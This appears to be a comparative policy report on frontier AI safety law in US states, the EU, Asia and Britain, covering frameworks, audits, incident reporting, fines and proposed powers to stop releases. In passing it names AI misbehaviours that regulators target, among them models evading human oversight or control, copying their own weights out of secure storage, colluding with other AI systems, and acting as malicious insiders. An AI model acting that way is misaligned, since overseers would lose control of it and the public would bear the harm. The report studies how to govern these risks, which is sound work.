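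The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes.

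The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements and why, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The White House accord requires no such publication.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
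|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes, with a right to sue | None | Yes, but no new right to sue |
| Maximum fine for breaching the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

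Illinois's anonymous whistleblower channel, with its monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, also appears in California's SB 53 in almost the same words, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an advance on California. The firm is right that New York's act has no whistleblower rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an amendment removed them from an early version.

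### A developer that skips a step

Suppose a developer has passed the compute threshold and had revenue of exactly $500 million last year. It has promised in its framework that, before each release, an outside team will test whether the new model can help with biological weapons. After a rival announces a launch, the developer releases its own model a week early without the test.

All three laws define a large developer as one with revenue *in excess of* $500 million, so a company with exactly $500 million has no legal duty to write a framework or follow it. One more dollar of revenue would bring the company under the clause on frameworks.

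In December 2026 only California's framework duty is in force. Nobody has been hurt and the model has deceived no one, so there is no critical safety incident and the Office of Emergency Services has no role. The employee who runs the testing programme is the most likely person to expose the violation, and the law protects them if they report it to the Attorney General. The Attorney General then decides whether to sue. A court could impose a penalty of up to $1 million, or 0.2% of the company's revenue, depending on severity. If the company also announced that the outside test had taken place, that would be a second violation and would double the maximum to 0.4% of revenue.

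The total grows as the other laws take effect. If the developer did the same thing in 2027 with a model available in New York, it could owe $1 million there too. In 2028, Illinois would add another $1 million, bringing the maximum for one skipped test to $3 million, or 0.6% of revenue. If the company had already broken all three laws once, the maximum would be $7 million, or 1.4%. The Illinois law also makes discovery more likely, because an auditor would look for this sort of gap.

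These fines are small compared with what a developer could gain by launching early. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $9.6 million a week, so an early launch that raised one week's sales by a little over a tenth would cover California's maximum fine. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the three-state maximum of $3 million is about half an hour's revenue.

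The fine is also the only remedy SB 53 names for this breach, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court to order the developer to stop. Any real deterrent has to come from the consequences of a public lawsuit, such as lost customers, angry staff and awkward questions from investors.

### Why legislators chose this design

This design addresses one of the best arguments for voluntary commitments, that statutes go out of date. SB 53 does not list approved tests. When researchers discover that a test no longer measures what they thought it did, a developer can replace it and publish the change with an explanation, without waiting for legislators to act. The law can therefore keep up with expert practice as long as the companies' own experts have some influence over the framework.

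This approach also suits legislators who are unsure how large the risks are. The committee's analysis quotes the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 on an "evidence dilemma": if governments act early, their rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, they may be unprepared when it comes. Compulsory disclosure does little harm if the risks turn out to be small, and if they are large, it gives officials a record of incidents and tests that they would not otherwise have.

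These bills also become law. The California Senate passed SB 53 by 29 to 8 in its final vote (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Anthropic had also backed SB 53, though two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

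The votes are weaker evidence for the newer design than they seem, because SB 1047 also passed the California legislature before the governor vetoed it. The newer design's advantage is that governors sign it, but in California and New York they did so only after legislators had removed the audits and most of the fines.

Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the House, defended it in broader terms at the signing. Capitol News Illinois reports that he compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, and argued that governments had built safeguards for those technologies rather than banning them or leaving them alone. The comparison supports having a law, but it supports this one less well, because carmakers and airlines do not write the safety standards they must meet. American regulators set minimum standards for brakes and certify aircraft designs before passengers board.

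Supporters also point to consistency. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom's hope that the act would shape "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", and New York and Illinois did copy its definitions and ten subjects. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law "another unique state standard". Both descriptions are partly right, because a developer can write one framework for all three states but must register separately in New York and Illinois and meet the 72-hour deadline.

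### Weak frameworks

Critics of the design can quote the committee's own analysis, which acknowledges that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. One developer could promise to withhold any model that scores above a stated level on a test of skill with dangerous viruses until two outside teams have approved its safeguards. Another could promise to "consider the results of appropriate evaluations". If both then released a dangerous model without any outside check, the first would have broken the law but the second probably would not.

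The act thus gives companies a reason to be vague, since they can be fined for breaking a precise promise. A company's lawyers may choose to write "may" instead of "will", as OpenAI's framework does on seeking the views of outside experts. New York's act counters this slightly by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. An Attorney General could also argue that an empty framework is not a "compliant document".

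A developer can also weaken its framework first and act afterwards, as some have already done with voluntary frameworks. The company in the example could have deleted its promise of outside testing on Monday and released the model on Tuesday. It would have had about four weeks to publish the new framework and its reasons. The state might argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes the new one, but the act does not settle this.

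Defenders reply that a company at least has to drop a promise publicly. It must give its reasons, and it risks a fine if they are misleading. Employees, journalists and rivals can compare the old and new versions of its framework, and can compare one company's framework with another's, since all of them cover the same subjects. This is better than a promise that a company can drop without explanation. But it works only on companies that mind being embarrassed, and the explanation may come after the model's release.

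Audits are a partial answer. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from companies' own accounts of their compliance to independent verification. Verification should catch a developer that secretly ignores its framework, but it does little about a weak framework, because the auditor checks whether the company met the act's requirements, and the act sets no maximum acceptable level of risk.

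In the passage that MultiState quotes, California's working group called for something more demanding, "independent risk assessment". That would mean an outsider judging how dangerous the model is as well as whether the company followed its procedures.

The remaining reply is that legislators can tighten the laws as they learn. From 2028, New York's office must use yearly reports to recommend any changes it thinks the act needs, and the Illinois agency must do the same from 2029. Some evidence suggests that legislators can act quickly. Ten months after California dropped compulsory audits, Illinois enacted them with the support of two of the largest developers. None of the three states has yet set a minimum for what a framework must promise.

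## The case for duties set in law and detailed in codes of practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets such a minimum in general terms by requiring developers of the most powerful models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The EU left experts to work out the details, with companies taking part. A developer whose vague framework satisfies California's SB 53 may still break the European law if the framework does nothing about a serious risk.

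Supporters of this approach think that legislators have the authority to require developers to control severe risks and to make them pay if they do not. But they think engineers are better placed to decide how a developer should test a model for skill with viruses, or what attacks its security should withstand. A code of practice settles such details for all the companies at once, and its drafters can revise it without reopening the law.

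### What the AI Act requires

The Act has two layers of rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The first layer applies to every "provider", roughly a company that develops such a model and offers it in the EU. As the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
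- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. (This rule and the thresholds below are in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the original text.)

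The second layer covers models with *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Operations used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data count towards the total.

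Duties in the EU do not depend on a company's revenue. The hypothetical company in the first section, whose revenue was too low for California to require a safety framework, would have every duty in both layers there.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. If a company approves a budget on 1 March for a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the notice is due by 15 March, probably long before the model exists. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the model's number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can access. It can change the threshold without new legislation.

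The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the four extra duties of a provider whose model has systemic risk:

1. evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
3. track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
4. protect the model and its hardware with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

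The list of duties in the law is short, and much of it depends on words like "adequate" and "undue". A company could read "without undue delay" as a day or a month. The Code of Practice contains the specific numbers.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the code in a process that involved nearly 1,000 participants, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote this chapter, which contains ten commitments (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

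#### Assessing and accepting risk

A signatory must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks its model might pose. For each risk, it gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the harm could come about, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

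The company then compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must add a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can defeat safeguards. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

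The company still chooses the risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable, so its framework can still be weak under the code. But it must show its work to the AI Office, which has legal powers. A signatory gives the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. By the time it releases a model, it must normally also submit a Model Report, with a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and all the relevant test results. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the quality of the test for themselves.

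The report must also explain the absence of any outside evaluator. The developer in the previous section that skipped its promised outside test would have to justify the gap to the regulator in writing. (The AI Office can let a signatory acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late, but the interim version must already contain the reasons for going ahead.)

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. This is useful because officials can learn what a company expects to build next, which no American state law requires companies to disclose.

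#### Reporting incidents

The code replaces "without undue delay" with four deadlines for a first report. Each starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
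| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The code gives a company twice as long to report a death as a breach, which is reasonable because a breach may still be spreading when the company finds it. The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days after that. Unlike SB 53, the code requires a company to report a serious theft of model weights, or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, even if nobody is hurt.

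#### Security

For cybersecurity, each signatory to the code names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outsiders with about ten experienced professionals, several months and a budget of up to €1 million. They must also include insiders, who can be AI models as well as disgruntled staff. A hostile state could easily spend more than €1 million, but for such cases the code only tells companies to consider other attackers they expect. The code exempts models less capable than one that anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

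### What a signature is worth

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, and that they will enjoy "increased trust". If the Commission fines a signatory, it must take the signatory's commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

Following the code gives a company less protection than a safe harbour would. The Act reserves the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that European bodies adopt at the Commission's request, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes compliance with the code as giving the same benefit. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company could in theory carry out every measure and still be in breach,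 but the Commission would find this a hard case to bring, having confirmed that the code is an adequate way to comply.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Neither Meta nor any of the large Chinese developers is on the list.

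Meta must still meet all the Act's requirements for its models, but it has to prove compliance by "alternative adequate means". The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with the code's and explains why they are enough. A company that refuses the code may therefore still end up going through it in detail. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about its practices. The same applies to xAI on transparency and copyright.

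A signatory may withdraw from the code at any time, but it would then be in Meta's position and keep all its statutory duties. A company that abandoned the White House's Joint Commitment would have no duties in its place. This difference is the best argument for backing a voluntary document with a law.

### The Commission's powers

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, it must wait until August 2027. Its powers reach any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports. They work roughly in this order:

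1. The Commission asks for documents or information.
2. It can demand access to the model and evaluate it, with independent experts if it wishes.
3. It can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.
4. It can request safeguards, or request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
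5. It can fine the company.

Refusing any of these requests, or giving misleading answers, can itself lead to a fine. An implementing regulation that came into force on 10 August sets out how companies must give access. The law firm CMS found that the draft let the Commission ask for source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission also accepts complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model, which may notice faults before officials do.

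The European Commission's *Article 93* lets officials request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". They can restrict or recall a model without such an evaluation, provided that doing so is "necessary and appropriate". A company does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so people will usually be using it already by the time officials disagree with its Model Report.

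The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

€600 million is far above €15 million, so the maximum penalty is €600 million, or about 11 days' turnover. Once all three laws are in force, California, New York and Illinois could together impose at most $3 million for a first skipped test.

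The fixed sum matters for companies with a turnover below €500 million, the point at which the two limits are equal. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in principle owe €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and hear the company's side. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

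The Commission had not fined any AI developer under these powers by early December 2026. A large maximum fine deters companies only if they expect the Commission to use it.

### South Korea, Japan and China

Three Asian countries have also combined statutes with softer guidance, in quite different proportions.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, looks most like the European law. Its Article 32 requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The legislature left the threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ operations. Under the decree, the duties apply only if the model also uses the most advanced technology and its risks could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic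 rights. Ministry guidelines add further detail, so the Korean government itself writes much of what Europe leaves to independent experts.

The penalties are very small. If a developer skips its risk assessment, the ministry can investigate and order it to stop or correct the breach. The ministry can fine the developer only if it ignores that order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The company with a turnover of €20 billion takes in that much in roughly half a minute. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, so none are due in 2026. The fine gives a foreign developer almost no reason to comply, though it might do so to stay on good terms with the Korean government.

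Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, relies on cooperation. It sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan national AI policy, and makes businesses that develop or use AI responsible for cooperating with that policy. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and can give companies guidance and advice. The act contains no compute threshold. It also sets no penalties or other consequences for companies that disregard its provisions, so they barely count as statutory duties under this report's definition. Other Japanese laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, still apply.

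China regulates AI services more tightly, but with a different aim. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with a marker in the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible notice.

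As in Europe, much of the detail is outside the law. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that calls for providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for models to refuse at least 95% of the questions they ought to refuse. These requirements are more specific than anything in the European code. But most of the tests concern banned content, discrimination and privacy, so a chatbot could pass them and still be very good at finding flaws in a power grid's software. China handles extreme risks largely through guidance and pledges. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance, promising among other things to red-team their models and set up safety teams.

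| | European Union | South Korea | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it? | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models that reach 10²⁶ operations and meet further criteria | Businesses that develop or use AI | Providers of generative AI services to the public |
| What exactly? | Documentation; for the largest models also risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports and security | Risk assessment and reduction, and a system for handling incidents | Cooperation with government policy | Security assessment, registration and labelling; extreme risks mostly through pledges |
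| Who checks? | The Commission's AI Office | The Ministry of Science and ICT | The government can study harmful cases and give advice | The Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators |
| What follows a breach? | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; possible restriction or recall | An order to correct it, then up to 30 million won; no fines during the grace period | No penalty in the act | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

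The four systems show that the existence of an AI statute is a poor guide to a company's obligations. Japan has a statute, but its effect on developers is closer to that of the White House accord than to that of the EU's Act. South Korea's statute imposes duties similar to the European ones but backs them with very small fines. The case for this approach is therefore a case for the European version, in which a regulator and large fines back the code.

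### Industry's hand in the code

Critics object that companies help to write the rules that will bind them. The Act allows the AI Office to invite providers to take part in drafting, and companies have more staff and more to gain than most other participants. The third draft of the safety chapter had 16 commitments, according to the European Commission, and the final version had ten after a last round of comments from interested parties.

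The number of commitments proves little, since the drafters could have merged some without dropping their content. The final text still requires companies to hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable and to give the regulator access to their framework, and a company writing rules for its own convenience would include neither requirement. The code does stay close to existing practice. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected passages from companies' own documents that were relevant to each measure in the third draft. Critics can take this closeness as a sign that industry set the standard, but defenders can reply that companies cannot call a rule impossible when others already follow it.

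A bigger worry is that signing is optional. The drafters needed the large developers' signatures, which gave those developers leverage they would not have had over a regulation. The developers also keep influence after signing, because signatories have a taskforce to discuss how to apply the code, though the AI Office chairs it, and any revised version binds only the companies that sign again.

The Act partly offsets industry's influence over the code. The AI Office and a board of national representatives had to judge the code adequate before companies could rely on it. The original text also let the Commission write common rules if the code was late or inadequate, so a company that wrecked the drafting might have ended up with rules it liked less. These safeguards depend on the Commission being willing to disappoint the companies, which it has not yet had to show. Still, industry's influence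 in Europe is over how to meet a duty, while in California each company also decides most of what its duty is.

### Falling behind the technology

The other objection is that a code goes out of date almost as fast as a statute. The Act called for codes by 2 May 2025, but the Commission did not publish Europe's until 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. The AI Office plans to review it at least every two years, which is slow for this industry.

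The drafters required signatories to use the "state of the art" instead of naming particular tests. They define it as the forefront of research, beyond even the industry's best practice, so signatories' obligations should rise as methods improve. Signatories must also reassess their frameworks at least once a year and generally send updated reports on their most capable models every six months.

This approach works only if good testing methods exist. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used several language models to match the questions in existing AI benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the code, and found gaps between what benchmarks measure and what regulators need to know. If nobody has a sound test for whether a model can evade human oversight, a company can use state-of-the-art methods and still learn very little. Changing how legislators and experts divide the work would not fix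 that, although the code at least also requires companies to do some open-ended testing.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, became far more capable after the code was published, so they are a fair test of how well it has aged. Its list of dangers has held up reasonably well. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the list already includes learning new tasks, coordination failures and collusion between AI systems.

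The statute may prove harder to update than the code. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers the incidents behind the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. The code includes measures for the period before release, but if a court decided that the Act does not apply then, those measures would be voluntary, and only the EU's legislators could create a duty to support them.

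## The case for a duty to prevent harm and a regulator that can stop a release

Under the European code, each company still decides which risks are acceptable and normally sends officials its reasons only when it is about to release the model. Some legislators want to take that decision away from companies. They think the law should require developers to have adequate safeguards and let a public body stop a release if they don't.

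A developer could comply with all three American state laws on frontier AI and still release a dangerous model. Suppose it publishes a precise framework, runs every test it promised and reports the results honestly. The tests show that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but the company releases it because it judges, as its framework allows, that its filters will stop most people who try. Under a duty of care, a court or regulator might decide that a reasonable developer would not have relied on those filters.

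Ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care, but courts usually apply it only after somebody is hurt and sues. That works poorly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a developer with $2 billion in assets causes $50 billion of damage, its victims can recover at most 4% of their losses from it, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to worry about the other $48 billion. This shortfall is the main reason for checking safeguards in advance.

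### Ten gaps in British law

Britain has no law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests models with the developers' consent. According to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the institute has tested more than 30 models, and its findings have led companies to change some of them before release. The government's policy is to regulate most AI at the point of use, so a bank's regulator, for example, oversees the bank's AI.

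In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of MPs from three parties, called for more than voluntary cooperation after hearing from current and former employees of the main developers. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee wrote that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute's safety assessment differs from the company's.

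In 2024 another committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to examine some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). Disagreement over results could be more serious than a lack of access. If the institute finds that a model can attack a power grid, the company may fix the fault, but it may also dispute the finding or release the model anyway, and the institute cannot stop the release.

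The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and made recommendations on each. Laws elsewhere already fill some of them, at least in part:

| Gap in Britain | Closest rule in the laws discussed so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Definitions of harms and acceptable risks | None; developers in Europe and America set their own thresholds |
| 2. Legal powers of access to models | The European Commission can demand access |
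| 3. Independent verification of safety claims | Illinois requires yearly audits of compliance from 2028 |
| 4. Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | California requires frameworks to cover internal use |
| 5. Evidence of safety before release | Signatories of the European code submit a Model Report |
| 6. Compulsory incident reporting | California and the EU require it; New York and Illinois will from January 2027 |
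| 7. Power to restrict or halt a release | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| 8. Safeguards for irreversible releases | Open-source models lose their EU exemptions if they pose a systemic risk |
| 9. Liability and redress | Mostly the ordinary law of negligence and defective products |
| 10. Protection for whistleblowers | California lets some employees sue over retaliation |

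The first gap is the hardest to fill, and none of the laws in the table fills it. The committee holds that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. If Parliament adopted this principle, a developer could no longer answer criticism by saying that its model had stayed within limits the developer set.

The eighth gap affects how a power to stop releases would have to work. Officials can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers. But once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy, and a recall achieves almost nothing. A regulator would therefore have to act before an open-weight model is released.

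#### The duty to prevent harm

The committee thinks Britain may need five approaches at once, because each has limits on its own:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

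A targeted law and a general duty work well together. The law can require specific precautions against biological weapons because legislators know about that danger. The duty also covers dangers that nobody listed, so a developer that discovers a new one cannot ignore it just because Parliament has not yet legislated.

For half a century, Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 has required employers to protect workers and the public as far as is "reasonably practicable". If prosecutors show that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Inspectors can also order a dangerous activity to stop immediately. A similar law for AI would combine a duty to prevent harm with a power to stop a release, but AI inspectors would lack the long record of accidents that guides factory inspectors.

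The committee's recommendations bind nobody. The government normally replies to such reports within two months, which would mean January 2027.

### An AI bill with prior approval

Two months earlier, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar conclusion in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), though that report is mostly about harm that AI already does, such as software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. The committee found that the developers of these systems have too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use them. A council that buys a system often cannot see how it works, so the committee wants responsibility to lie with those best able to prevent the harm.

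It called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, which could take systems off the market. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, sets out the main elements:

- Obligations would increase with the risk. Shopping assistants would have light ones.
- Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them.
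- Everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system would have to exercise due diligence, according to their role.
- The law would ban some uses outright, such as subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions.

The proposed bans would also cover very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including systems that can evade human control. The committee's examples are artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities.

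Prior approval would give a regulator more control than the European Commission has, since the company would have to wait for an answer. It would also affect many more companies than a law on frontier developers, because a small firm's recruitment software could easily pose a high risk to human rights. The ban on uncontrollable systems would be much harder to apply, because someone would have to decide before or during training whether a model could escape control, and tests for that ability are poor.

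The committee reminded ministers that the government had promised in the King's Speech of July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced such a bill, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported that month.

### The duty of care in the US Senate

In September 2026, US senators discussed a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that companies would have had to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks".

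The Secretary of Commerce would have enforced the duty. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan, the Secretary could have asked a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and sent government auditors to test its products. By contrast, SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to prove that a company broke its own rules.

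The sanction under discussion was a power to block the release of an unsafe model. A company could have challenged the decision in federal court, but negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. An important detail was whether officials would need a judge's permission before blocking a model or the company would have to sue while its model stayed off the market. Neither Reuters story mentions a fine for failing to take reasonable steps.

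The proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as AI that helps design nuclear or biological weapons. This would have given developers a single national rule, but it would have overridden some laws that states had just passed.

The talks quickly ran into trouble. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a split over how far to go. President Trump then said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted national laboratories to test the most powerful models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that she issued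 her own plan for catastrophic risks the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for victims to sue developers. The duty of care had not become law by early December.

### The FRONTIER Act

The senators' proposal is known only from the accounts of aides and lobbyists, but the full text of a bill in the US House of Representatives is available. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte and dated 22 July, divides developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

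| Tier | Who is in it? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | A public safety framework; a yearly outside audit of compliance with it; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
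| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The spending test covers companies that the state laws miss. California would not require a safety framework from the hypothetical developer in the first section, because its revenue of $200 million was too low. The FRONTIER Act would require one if the developer had spent $1 billion on AI development in three years, as a well-funded start-up easily might.

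The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly, counting stolen weights and loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. California lets each company decide how strict its framework is, but under the bill a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements and review them every year.

#### Outside verification

The rules for the largest developers come closest to a test of adequate safeguards. An outside body that wants to be a verifier must apply to the Under Secretary for a licence, show that it is independent of the AI industry, and explain which tests and methods it will use. The process then runs as follows:

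1. The developer hires a verifier and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
2. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, and recommends corrections if they are not.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about the recommendations.
4. The verifier has seven more days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
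5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the main findings and the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Verification under the FRONTIER Act is much more demanding than the Illinois audit, which checks compliance with the Illinois act's requirements. A FRONTIER Act verifier could find that a company had followed its framework perfectly but that the framework was too weak.

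A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, so it has a reason to be strict. But the bill protects it from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection should encourage firms to enter a risky new business, but it also removes one of the usual penalties for careless work.

#### Where it falls short of a duty to prevent harm

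The bill does not directly penalise a developer for having inadequate safeguards. A very large developer can owe up to $1 million a day for procedural failures: failing to hire a verifier, denying it access, withholding a report or misrepresenting its response. The penalty clause on verification does not cover ignoring the verifier's recommendations.

Suppose a verifier reports that a model's protections against misuse in cyberattacks are too weak and recommends a stronger filter. The developer replies on time that it plans only a small change. The verifier gives its opinion that this is inadequate, and the developer publishes a summary. The developer has met its duties under that part of the bill, and the model may stay on the market.

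The Under Secretary could narrow this gap by setting strict minimum requirements for frameworks, because large developers must comply with their frameworks or face fines. The bill also calls for rules on when corrective action is required. But a future Under Secretary could write weak rules, whereas a duty in the statute would remain until Congress changed it.

#### Emergency orders

The government could intervene if a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. This power is broader than the European power to recall a product because the Secretary could halt a training run.

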